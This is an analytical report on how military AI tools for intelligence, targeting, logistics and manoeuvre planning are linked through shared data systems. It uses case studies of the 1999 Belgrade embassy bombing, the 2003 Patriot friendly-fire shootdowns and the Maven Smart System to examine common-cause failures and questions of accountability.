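# How military AI for logistics, intelligence, targeting and manoeuvre planning is linked in shared command systems

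## What links military AI functions, and why the links matter

Command and control is the work of deciding what military forces should do and making sure they do it. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) in at least four parts of that work. Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) means collecting and interpreting information about an adversary and the battlefield. Targeting means finding, checking, ranking and assigning things to strike, and assessing the results. Logistics means supplying units with fuel, ammunition, food and spare parts. Manoeuvre planning means working out where, when and in what order forces should move. Most of the software is AI decision support, which gathers data, presents options and passes on orders while a person makes the formal decision.

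For a long time each function had its own staff, computers and account of the situation. Breaking Defense (2025), reporting on US Army trials, described intelligence, logistics and "fires" (artillery, rockets and missiles) as separate staff sections. Air forces worked similarly. *Joint All-Domain Command and Control for Modern Warfare* (Lingel, Hagen and colleagues, 2020), a study for the US Air Force, describes air operations centres that planned on a 72-hour cycle, kept data of different secrecy levels on unconnected machines and relied heavily on Microsoft Office files. Armed forces are now replacing such arrangements with a common data layer, a shared system for storing and exchanging data that all applications in a command system read from and write to.

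Researchers often study these functions separately, with good reason. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) sorts military AI into types and warns that a criticism of one type may not apply to another. A face-matching tool and an ammunition forecast, for example, fail in different ways. But once the forecast depends on what the targeting software proposes, a list of each tool's own weaknesses omits the errors that can pass from the targeting software into the forecast.

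### A battery and its software

In a hypothetical strike, a drone films vehicles beside a road, and recognition software labels one of them a rocket launcher. A targeting tool puts the launcher near the top of its list and proposes an artillery battery, a unit with a handful of guns, that is in range and has the right shells. An officer approves, and the guns fire forty rounds. A supply tool subtracts forty from the battery's stock and schedules a truck. Firing gives away the guns' position, so a planning tool proposes a new site a few kilometres away, and the truck's route changes to match.

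Suppose the launcher was actually a farm lorry. The strike is the worst result, but the error has also used up ammunition, sent a truck to this battery when a neighbour needed it more, and possibly set the guns moving to face a threat that does not exist. An error in logistics can also affect targeting. If a gunner types 400 rounds in place of 40, the battery looks empty. The targeting tool then offers the next target to another unit with a different weapon, and nobody in the targeting cell has any reason to suspect the ammunition ledger. Coupling is the degree to which a change or error in one function alters what another function does.

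Logisticians in a US Army corps have already built part of this chain. *From Reactive to Proactive* (Payne and Tan, 2026) describes exercises in 2025 in which logs from the artillery's fire-control software fed an ammunition display in the Maven Smart System, the corps's main command platform. Another vendor's tool used the same logs to generate resupply courses of action (candidate plans for a commander to choose from). Soldiers still entered the type and number of rounds by hand at the gun, so the corps kept using its traditional status reports to verify the stock.

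### The case for linking

Payne and Tan write that corps planners previously had to keep contacting subordinate units to find out how much ammunition the corps had. They added up the answers by hand, just in time for targeting meetings. Every manual transfer between the fires and logistics systems caused delays and errors. A targeting cell that works from yesterday's stock figures will eventually assign a mission to a gun with no shells.

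Shared data also reduces conflicting versions of the same information. In Defense One's *Army moves to link a full division with its next-gen C2 prototype* (2026), Major General Pat Ellis, commander of the 4th Infantry Division, said that fires, logistics and intelligence staff could now see the same information, which spared him an "hour-long staff meeting". A few of the division's armoured vehicles carried sensors that reported fuel and ammunition levels directly, so no one had to write a report before ordering more.

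The argument from speed is partly about survival. In *Supporting Command and Control for Land Forces on a Data-Rich Battlefield*, a paper for the British think tank RUSI, Watling (2023) points out that long-range missiles now threaten any large headquarters an enemy can find. Headquarters must therefore shrink and scatter, and a small staff does not have time to move data between systems by hand. Watling expects AI to draft schemes of manoeuvre from the terrain and the enemy's strength, for a human to choose from and adjust.

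Speeding up one function alone also creates problems, because guns that find their targets faster are of limited use if shells arrive no faster than before. In *The Future of Sustainment*, Lieutenant General Michelle Donahue (2026), the US Army's logistics chief, reports that an exercise called Ivy Sting 2 exposed a significant problem in matching the pace of ammunition resupply to new artillery software.

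Most of this testimony comes from officers describing programmes they run or want, and none of them offers a count of errors before and after linking. The gain in speed is plausible, but the gain in accuracy depends on whether retyping introduced more errors than it caught. A clerk who copies a map reference from one screen to another will sometimes get it wrong, but may also notice that the reference is in the middle of a lake. Automation removes both the copying mistakes and the clerk's check. The case for linking also does not require connecting every system to every other. Watling, who favours far more automation, calls a single architecture for all military networks a mistake and proposes three, with common data standards so that selected information can pass between them.

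### Four kinds of link

The simplest link is shared data, where several tools read the same record. If the launcher's position is in the common data layer, the targeting tool uses it to aim, the supply tool to route trucks away from danger and the planning tool to place the guns. Correcting the record improves the output of all three, but an error makes them all wrong in the same way. Their agreement then looks like confirmation, even though it may come from a single report.

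When tools are chained, one tool's result becomes another's input, and the uncertainty in that result is often lost. The recognition software may give a 62 per cent chance that a vehicle is a launcher but pass only the word "launcher" to the next tool. Assumptions can also be passed on unseen. Payne and Tan describe an ammunition forecast that assumed every unit would fire its whole daily allowance and every resupply mission would succeed. They call both assumptions flawed. A planning tool that started from this forecast would rely on them without displaying them.

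Two tools can also fail together without exchanging any data if they share a platform or an AI model. A bad update to the platform stops both at once. If one vision model both proposes targets and checks the proposals, the check will miss whatever the model cannot recognise. The U.S. Army's *NGC2 at the Tactical Edge* describes soldiers using one artillery application from the targeting cell to the howitzer crew, without "fighting their own systems". However, a fault in that application may appear at every one of those steps.

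Feedback, the hardest link to see, occurs when an action changes the data used for later advice. Suppose a supply tool forecasts heavy firing by an artillery battery and sends it extra shells. The targeting tool favours units with plenty of shells, so it gives the battery more missions and the battery fires more. The forecast then looks accurate, although it partly caused the demand it predicted. Both tools have worked as their designers intended. A software diagram can show shared data, chained outputs and common platforms, but not a feedback loop that runs through events on the battlefield.

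### "Changing anything changes everything"

Commercial software engineers ran into these problems years ago. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper from Google, explains why systems that learn from data become so expensive to maintain. The paper is old for its field and does not discuss war, but its account of how one model disrupts another still holds.

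When a single model takes several inputs, it learns in training how much weight to give each one in the presence of the others. If the pattern of values in one input changes, the best weights for all the rest may change too. Sculley and colleagues call this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and extend it to settings, thresholds and the choice of training data. If the battery got a new drone camera, a tool that had learned to weigh the old camera's images against radio intercepts would now weigh them wrongly, even though nobody had changed the tool or the intercepts.

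Fixing one component can make another perform worse. Suppose the recognition software has been overconfident, reporting 90 per cent certainty when it is right only 70 per cent of the time. The ranking tool downstream was trained on those reports, so it gives them less weight. The supplier then fixes the fault, and the software correctly reports 70 per cent. The ranking tool still applies the same discount, so it now ranks real launchers too low. This happens even though the supplier's tests show an improvement and the ranking tool still passes every test it passed before. Sculley and colleagues describe the general mechanism, in which a model fitted to a miscalibrated input performs worse when that input is silently corrected.

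The paper's most relevant warning for a military data layer is about undeclared consumers, which are systems that read a model's predictions from a file or log without the owner's knowledge. The owner can then no longer tell what a change will break. The paper notes that engineers under deadline pressure will use "the most convenient signal at hand", and a common data layer is designed to make signals convenient. The platform that Payne and Tan used lets staff build their own applications with little or no programming, and the two logisticians are openly pleased to have used a fires system for supply. They had good reason, and they published what they did. The next user may not, and whoever maintains the artillery log may not know that another system depends on it.

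Owners can reduce these problems by restricting access, labelling every data source so that software can trace who depends on it, or giving each consumer a frozen copy of a signal until someone has vetted the new version. Sculley and colleagues acknowledge that frozen copies go stale. This is a nuisance for a web company, but a stale list of targets can kill people, so an armed force cannot rely on frozen copies alone.

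### Complexity, tight coupling and the aircraft carrier

The harm a surprise does depends on how long people have to catch it. The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory on this point in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He distinguished two easily confused properties. Interactive complexity is the potential for parts of a system to affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a system has so little spare time or stock that an effect spreads before people can stop it.

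In the battery example, a typing error can divert a target to another unit because the system is complex, and whether anyone finds the error before that unit fires depends on how tightly the system is coupled. Lingel and colleagues judged the 72-hour cycle out of step with a digital world, but its slack left time to catch errors. Without slack, an error can do serious damage before anyone corrects it. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

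Perrow concluded that a system with both properties will have serious accidents whatever its operators do. He called these accidents "normal" because they are inevitable, even if they are rare. Extra safeguards may not help, because each one adds complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

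Some organisations, however, do dangerous, hurried work and seldom fail. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) draws on time spent aboard US Navy aircraft carriers. For every landing, crews must adjust the four engines that control the stopping cables to suit the aircraft's weight and speed. Separate teams set the engines by hand in separate compartments, while as many as a dozen people listen in for anything out of place. By April 1987, the USS *Enterprise* had completed 250,000 such landings, which required about a million settings, and no recorded setting error had cost an aircraft. Even the most junior sailor on deck could halt flight operations without asking permission, and faced no penalty for being wrong.

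*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that aircraft carriers had little complexity or tight coupling, so their impressive record does not show that a well-run organisation can manage both together. Crews could delay or divert an aircraft, especially in peacetime, when researchers observed them. Air traffic control, another common example, is safe because its designers split the sky into sectors with controlled handovers and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. A later book, *Organizing for Reliability*, adds that the flight deck is one unit within a much larger organisation and may not represent the rest.

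Dulac and colleagues criticise Perrow almost as strongly, arguing that he is pessimistic because he treats redundancy as the only engineering remedy. Designers can also remove hazards, simplify systems and decouple their parts. That seems right, and it means the outlook for linked command systems depends on design choices. But decoupling slows them down, and speed is a large part of why armed forces link these systems, so they will not readily accept the delay.

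### When two checks share a cause

The carrier crews also had the advantage of independence. The teams worked in separate compartments, so one team's slip did not spread to the others. Rochlin and colleagues note a single exception, that all four settings could be wrong together if the error came from the tower that gave the order. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several checks or components fail together because they depend on the same faulty thing.

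A short formula shows how much it matters. Suppose two checks stand between a wrong target and a strike, say an image-recognition tool and a comparison with a database of protected sites. Each check misses a wrong target with probability p. Of those misses, a share b has a cause common to both checks, such as an out-of-date record on which both rely. The common cause strikes with probability bp, and then both checks miss. Each check also misses for reasons of its own with probability (1 − b)p, and both do so by coincidence with probability ((1 − b)p)². Adding the two routes gives

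P(both miss) ≈ bp + ((1 − b)p)²

The sum is approximate because it leaves out a tiny overlap between the routes. The table sets p at 5 per cent. Its last column adds a third check of the same quality, exposed to the same common cause.

| Share of misses with a common cause (b) | Two checks both miss | Three checks all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 2.5% |
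| 1 | 5% | 5% |

If two checks are fully independent, they let through 25 of every 10,000 wrong targets. If half the misses share a cause (b = 0.5), they let through about 256, and if all the misses do, the second check catches nothing that the first missed. A third check barely helps when b is large, because no number of checks can push the share of wrong targets that get through below bp. With b at 0.5, halving each check's miss rate to 2.5 per cent still lets through about 1.3 per cent of wrong targets, while cutting b to 0.1 without improving the checks lowers the figure to 0.7 per cent.

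There is no published figure for b in a real command system, and testing each check on its own cannot supply one, because such a test measures p. Research on language models suggests that buying from two suppliers is a weak guarantee of independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Models from the same developer, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed more. So did more accurate models, which means that a buyer who chooses the two best may get less independence. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated relationship, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

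*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 yes-or-no questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. That figure should be discounted somewhat, because the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who both say 60 per cent will be too high together or too low together even if they share no flaw. Neither study tested models on drone images or target lists, so the results are no basis for guessing the value of b, but they are a reason to measure it before relying on a second check.

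### Assurance and attribution

Assurance is justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably in use, built from claims, evidence and an argument joining them. For the battery, a claim might be that its software will not propose a strike on a hospital. The evidence might be separate test results for the recognition software, the ranking tool and the database of protected sites. Arguing from those results to the claim about the whole system usually depends on composability, which means that the behaviour of the whole can be inferred from tests of the parts and their specified connections. An undeclared consumer is by definition missing from those connections, so the inference does not account for it. A shared cause can also make the conclusion false even when every test result is true.

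Watling accepts that staff often won't be able to follow how an AI tool reached its output, and suggests giving each tool a clear purpose and judging it by its results. That is sensible for a tool that works alone, but when tools are linked, the result depends on several of them and can hide their individual errors. For example, recognition software might place a launcher 300 metres too far north, and a faulty map conversion might then move it 300 metres south. The shell would still hit the launcher, and every tool in the chain would be judged a success.

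Technical attribution traces an outcome to the data, component or action that caused it, while legal attribution assigns the outcome to a person or state that must answer for it. Either is possible without the other. Investigators may establish that a strike went wrong because a contractor's software failed to refresh one coordinate, without settling whether the contractor, the officer who approved the strike or the state whose forces fired must answer for it. A state may also accept responsibility for a strike by its forces before anyone knows which tool caused the error.

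Sometimes an accident may happen without any tool being faulty. Rochlin and colleagues challenge Perrow's pessimism, but they explain that a "normal" accident results mainly from the system's design, regardless of who is blamed later. Dulac and colleagues add that components can interact unsafely even when each works correctly, as the ammunition forecast and the targeting tool did when they drove each other's figures upward. An investigator can reconstruct such an interaction only from provenance, the record of where each piece of data came from, when, and what has been done to it. If the data layer overwrites an old coordinate when somebody corrects it, and keeps no copy, that evidence is lost.

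## Belgrade 1999 and Patriot 2003, two failures before modern AI

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring 20 staff. The embassy had been misidentified as the crew's assigned target, the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement (FDSP), an agency that supported the Yugoslav military. Four years later, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

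Neither case involved machine learning, but both depended on people, databases and software passing results to one another. Governments published enough of their investigations to show where the errors entered and why nobody stopped them. The cases seem to offer opposite lessons, because in Belgrade several checks drew on the same outdated data, while the battery that destroyed the Tornado had little connection to the wider air-defence network.

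### From a street address to coordinates

The CIA had a street address for the FDSP, Bulevar Umetnosti 2 in New Belgrade, but guided bombs need coordinates. The *State Dept. Report on Accidental Bombing of Chinese Embassy*, which Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering presented in Beijing in June 1999, explains how an intelligence officer in Washington tried to work out the coordinates from the address. None of the officer's three maps marked the FDSP, but they marked two hotels and the Serbian Socialist Party's headquarters, about a mile to the east, and the officer had addresses for all three. The officer drew parallel lines from those buildings across to Bulevar Umetnosti, assuming that a house number on one street would be level with the same number on the next.

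Soldiers use this kind of method to estimate the position of a distant object. In a city, it works only if parallel streets number their buildings in the same sequence, with odd and even numbers on the same sides. Some of those assumptions were wrong in New Belgrade, and the lines led to a building about 300 metres from the real headquarters.

A rough estimate does little harm while everyone knows that it is rough. Hamre (1999), then deputy defence secretary, testified in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* that senior officers would have questioned the location if the target folder had described the method. CIA director George Tenet testified at the same hearing, and according to the CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), the agency held three meetings on the proposal at which nobody explained or questioned the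 method. The folder went forward without a warning, and later reviewers assumed that the location was accurate. Software systems that feed results to one another can also pass on an estimate without showing how uncertain it is.

The agency also did not normally assemble target packages on its own, and it had no written guidelines for the officers who put this one together.

### Checks that used the same data

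Reviewers at US European Command compared the coordinates on the target sheet with a database entry by an analyst at the National Imagery and Mapping Agency. The CIA and the State Department both call this process circular in their accounts. Such a comparison can catch a mistyped digit but cannot show that the coordinates belong to the wrong building.

Staff also searched several databases, including a "no-hit list" of buildings that aircraft must not bomb, for embassies, hospitals, schools and places of worship near the target. The search found nothing because the Chinese embassy had moved to New Belgrade in 1996, and every database that contained it still gave the old site, about four miles away. According to the State Department, the people who built the databases had not worked independently, so the same outdated address appeared in each. In the common-cause formula, b was close to 1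 for this building. Satellite images were independent evidence, but they showed no flag, seal or other marking.

The embassy's correct address was easy to find elsewhere. It was in the telephone book, American officials had visited the building, and a 1997 report mentioned the address in passing, but nobody had entered it in the databases. Tenet explained that these existed "to catalog targets not non-targets", and that foreign embassies received little attention. That priority is reasonable for a target list, but a no-strike list is useful only if somebody keeps track of the non-targets.

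Shared data therefore explains about half of what went wrong. It explains why the reviewers missed the mistake, but not the mistake itself, which one officer made by drawing lines on a map. In its statement, the CIA puts more weight on the databases and argues that staff would have recognised the mistake if the embassy's correct location had been in them. That is probably true, but if the officer's lines had ended at a block of flats, a perfect list of embassies would not have stopped the bomber from striking the wrong building.

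### A misleading success rate

Hamre told the committee that aircraft had attacked over 900 targets and that, to his knowledge, this was the only one that analysts had placed in the wrong building. He said the system appeared to have worked for 99.9 per cent of targets. The figure was provisional because investigators had not yet explained 14 of the campaign's 30 cases of unintended damage.

Hundreds of correct target locations are also weak evidence that reviewers would catch a wrong one, because correct locations give them no mistake to catch. A good record may even make reviewers less careful. Pickering told the Chinese government that so many correct locations in the past had given everyone high confidence in the procedures. Commanders could have learned more by planting a few false locations in the process and counting how many reached the final list.

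### A telephone call to Naples

One intelligence officer suspected an error. The officer had no part in the proposal and heard of it by chance, but remembered seeing a few years earlier that the FDSP was a block away. According to the CIA statement, the officer telephoned the military task force in Naples on Tuesday 4 May and found information that evening that supported the doubt, but left for two days' training without passing it on. Back at work on Friday 7 May, the officer learned that the building was on that night's list and called Naples again, but the bomber was already on its way. Staff in Europe took the message to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate FDSP target.

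The one person who doubted the location had no reliable way to reach a commander, and the doubt never reached anyone senior enough to stop the strike. Unlike junior sailors on an aircraft carrier, the officials who discussed it by telephone could not halt the operation themselves. Missing connections therefore contributed to the Belgrade failure as well as shared data, since what the diplomats knew about the embassy never reached the databases either.

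### Who answered for Belgrade

Tenet accepted ultimate responsibility for intelligence's part in the bombing. Hamre did not want the CIA to take the blame, because the military drops the bombs, and called the bombing "our error". He also said the mapping agency was not at fault, because an analyst had misused its map. The United States apologised and, according to a committee that advised the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, agreed to pay $28 million to the Chinese government and $4.5 million to the families of the dead and injured.

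The CIA took eleven months to discipline its staff. Swan (2000), in *CIA-Embassy*, a Voice of America report, says the agency dismissed one mid-level employee and punished six others, including a senior officer and four managers. A lawyer for one of the six called them scapegoats for a failure of the system. *CIA officer says embassy bombing avoidable*, an Associated Press report, covers a lawsuit with a similar complaint, in which a CIA officer said his boss could have consulted people who knew Belgrade. The Independent reported that Tenet commended the junior officer who had raised the doubt.

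The tribunal's committee advised against a criminal investigation. It reasoned that the aircrew had received the wrong target, and that senior leaders had relied on wrong information from "officials of another agency". Each group could attribute the error to someone earlier in the chain. The committee's discussion of the bombing does not address whether those officials might be criminally responsible.

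Almost all of the technical explanation comes from the American government. The committee worked mainly from public documents, and NATO had answered the prosecutor's specific questions only in general terms. The accounts from the CIA, the State Department and the Pentagon agree closely, but they don't independently confirm one another because they draw on the same internal inquiries. Pickering acknowledged that many people in China believed the attack was deliberate, but replied that the United States had no motive and that nobody could have planned a set of errors that began in 1997. His argument is reasonable, but the committee could not test it against the databases.

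### The Tornado and the isolated battery

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and missile launchers, and a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. Software classifies the objects that the radar detects. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that a battery in semi-automatic mode fires only when an operator authorises it, while one in automatic mode fires unless an operator intervenes. Hawley is a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the system.

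In Iraq the Patriot batteries' main job was to destroy ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions. Crews relied on identification friend or foe (IFF) to recognise friendly aircraft. In IFF, a ground station sends a radio signal and equipment on the aircraft replies. Coalition aircraft used an unencrypted code called Mode 1 and an encrypted one called Mode 4.

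The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. On the night of 22 March 2003, the Tornado had just begun its descent towards a base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery tracked it. The software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to cover those used worldwide, and the Tornado's flight path met them. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the aircraft did not reply. Its IFF had a fault unknown to the airmen, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

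The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could radio a neighbouring battery, which had voice and data links to battalion headquarters, but the crew lacked a wide picture of the airspace. According to the inquiry, such a picture would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The inquiry listed the battery's isolation as one of eight contributory factors, which it did not rank. The table's second column is an inference from the inquiry's summary.

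| Contributory factor | Could a full link to battalion headquarters have changed it? |
|---|---|
| Broad criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles | No |
| Rules of engagement that allowed fire on that classification | No |
| Training to fire early and trust the system | No |
| Battery operating on its own | Yes |
| No Mode 1 codes at the battery | Possibly |
| Undetected fault in the Tornado's IFF | No |
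| Return route that ignored Patriot positions | No; air planners needed a link to Patriot units |
| Misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF | No |

The inquiry suggested that poor connections might explain why the battery had difficulty getting the Mode 1 codes. But if a power failure had disabled all of the Tornado's IFF, the aircraft could not have answered a Mode 1 signal either.

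Isolation contributed to the loss of the Tornado but was not the only cause. The inquiry found that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement, even with the battery isolated. The missing equipment would have let the crew see more, but perhaps not much more, because it would not have fixed the poor links between Patriot and other systems. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that Patriot batteries, AWACS radar aircraft and warships with the Aegis air-defence system lacked the links to share and match their tracks. A battery could be "very much alone", with a battalion headquarters as its closest connection.

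### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board also questioned whether automatic operation suited this war. Automatic operation made sense for a heavy missile attack, when people cannot keep up. But in 30 days Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software mistook just one sortie in 4,500 for a missile, it would raise about as many false alarms as there were real missiles.

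Patriots destroyed two friendly aircraft. That was about one for every 20,000 sorties, but two of the eleven targets they engaged. The other nine targets were incoming missiles, and all nine engagements were successes or probable successes, so the system would have scored nearly full marks on a test that counted only how many missiles it stopped.

*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, describes a third incident, in which a Patriot battery's radar locked on to a US F-16 and the pilot destroyed it with a missile. Nobody was hurt. The pilot thought the battery was an enemy system, just as Patriot units had misidentified friendly aircraft.

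### The F/A-18 and the connected batteries

The Patriot batteries involved in the shootdown of a US Navy jet on 2 April 2003 were connected, which suggests that isolation was not the main danger. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. One battery mistook Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery detected the same track and concluded that the missile was heading for it. These reports made the operators at all three sites "increasingly confident" that the threat was real.

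The reports were not independent. Hawley attributes the false track to radar interference. According to *Machine Failing*, Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could generate false missile tracks. If that happened here, the extra radar helped create the false track that it seemed to confirm.

The launch was unintended. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby while the rest of the system stayed in automatic mode, so that someone would take a second look before a launch. When the false track appeared, an officer at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. But in automatic mode a ready launcher would fire at once. Hawley writes that the officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. There was no ballistic missile for the interceptor's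 seeker to find, and it locked on to the F/A-18. The communications link had carried the order correctly, but the order's effect depended on the mode the battery's system was in.

Crews with less contact sometimes made better decisions. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television investigation that relies partly on unnamed Army sources, reports that a battery about 100 miles further back received orders to fire on the other F/A-18 in the pair. Its officers had more time, so they examined the flight data and did not shoot. The next day, the battery that had shot White down lost contact with its command centre while its screens showed 15 missiles at once. It had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held back. If these reports are right, the network had failed to protect aircraft, but officers did so when they had time to check the data or distrusted the system.

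Linked systems can also confuse one object with another. *Machine Failing* discusses a disputed account of why the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's Aegis system may have changed the airliner's track number to match one from another ship, then given the old number to a US Navy aircraft that was landing. Crew members who asked about the old number would have been told that the aircraft was descending, although the airliner was not.

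A missing link can be as dangerous as a shared one, but adding links helps only if they bring evidence that a battery lacks. A track from a different kind of sensor, or knowledge of which aircraft were due back, might have saved the Tornado. The batteries that shot down the F/A-18 were connected mainly to other Patriots with the same weakness. The Defense Science Board expected a planned successor to Patriot to give crews a much better picture through its connections to other air-defence systems. Such connections are a good response to the Tornado's loss, but they would prevent an accident like White's only if the other systems did not share the Patriot's errors and crews knew what their orders would do.

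### Warnings before the war and blame after it

The US military had evidence of several of these faults before the invasion. The Defense Science Board noted that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled by the lack of resolve to fix it. *Machine Failing* cites the analyst Paul Scharre's finding that operational tests had shown Patriots could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. This weakness was important in the Tornado's case, but the Army had neither corrected it nor taught operators about it.

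The false tracks were harder to find because they arose from radars interfering with each other. A test of a single battery could have passed without producing any. Riggs reports that a trainer from Raytheon, the manufacturer, could not reproduce them for practice. A battery in Jordan had seen false tracks before the invasion, but according to an internal Army report that Riggs quotes, units in Kuwait never received the information.

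The Defense Science Board says there was often too little data to establish afterwards exactly what had failed. Riggs reports that none of the data recorders worked in the battalion that shot down the F/A-18.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports Central Command's finding that those who shot down the Tornado had followed existing procedures and rules. Central Command also said that the F/A-18 case warranted no disciplinary action. Hawley, however, reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer at battalion headquarters for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

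*Machine Failing* traces much of the problem to procurement officials and contractors, who consulted operators only when it was too late to change the design. It notes that the official report on the *Vincennes* mentions the captain more than 70 times in 153 pages but never mentions the company that developed the Aegis system. Counting names is a crude measure, but it suggests that the inquiry concentrated on the people closest to the launch.

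After the second shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, no more missiles came. The Army later added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the software, but Hawley found that similar errors still occurred when tests of software upgrades departed from the script.

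Friendly fire of this kind has continued with other systems. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy jet over the Red Sea in December 2024, after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. In March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15s during Iranian attacks. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), issued during the investigation, gave no cause.

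## Maven Smart System, one platform for many functions

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could see little beyond its own radar. Two decades later, the Maven Smart System let staff in an American headquarters view drone video, satellite images, the positions of friendly units and a list of available weapons on one screen. The software grew out of a much narrower project to recognise objects in imagery.

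### From imagery to command

The US military collects far more imagery than its analysts can examine. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate by the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. In April 2017 Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work created a team, soon known as Project Maven, to bring machine learning into military operations. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested. Palantir, which makes software for combining and analysing data, took its place and has been the main industry partner since.

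Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, wanted to connect intelligence with operations as well as speed up analysis. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study based on interviews and on watching an exercise, says Cukor found a willing partner in the XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army formation that commands several divisions and deploys at short notice. The corps wanted to find targets for its artillery. This shift towards targeting took money from the intelligence community's original plans and caused friction between intelligence and artillery staff.

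The corps began its trials, called Scarlet Dragon, in 2020. In the first, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in a commercial satellite image of Fort Liberty, North Carolina, and the system passed the tank's position to a Marine missile unit. According to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* (2024), that transfer took 743 minutes, and the corps later cut it to less than a minute. One of the corps' generals said in a conference speech that Scarlet Dragon was initially "just a fires exercise" (MeriTalk, 2024), but the other services soon joined with their own sensors and weapons. In January 2023 corps staff sent targets to an artillery brigade in Nevada, which fired live rounds, and to a B-52, which dropped live bombs at Fort Liberty.

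In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year, $480 million contract to take Maven from prototype to general use. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that the contract covered thousands of users at five major commands, including those for Europe, the Middle East and military transport. A year later Maven had more than 20,000 users. A Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September, after the war with Iran had raised demand. On 1 October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, including the reserves, on every network their staff may use. The previous licence covered only selected commands and a single secret network, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

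In these totals, a clerk who files a report counts the same as an officer who assigns targets. The totals measure how widely Maven has spread, not how accurate it is.

In September 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described Maven as expanding into logistics, readiness, budgeting and the disposition of forces (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Two weeks later he told a conference that the military was "really good" at tactical uses of data but not at integrating its supply chains. Maven is still mainly a targeting system with newer functions attached, and several proposals for running ammunition supply through it have not been implemented.

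### The path of one target

The table traces a target from a satellite image to an artillery unit. It combines the XVIII Airborne Corps' procedure with Pentagon demonstrations, and other units may arrange the steps differently.

| Step | Who or what acts | What goes to the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Taking in data | Software | Images and reports in one store |
| Detection | Software | A labelled object at a position |
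| Sharing | Software | A mark on a map that the whole staff can see |
| Vetting | People | An accepted target |
| Pairing with a weapon | Software ranks options, people choose | A target matched to a unit |
| Approval | People | Permission to send the order |
| Transfer to artillery control | Software | Target data and a fire order |

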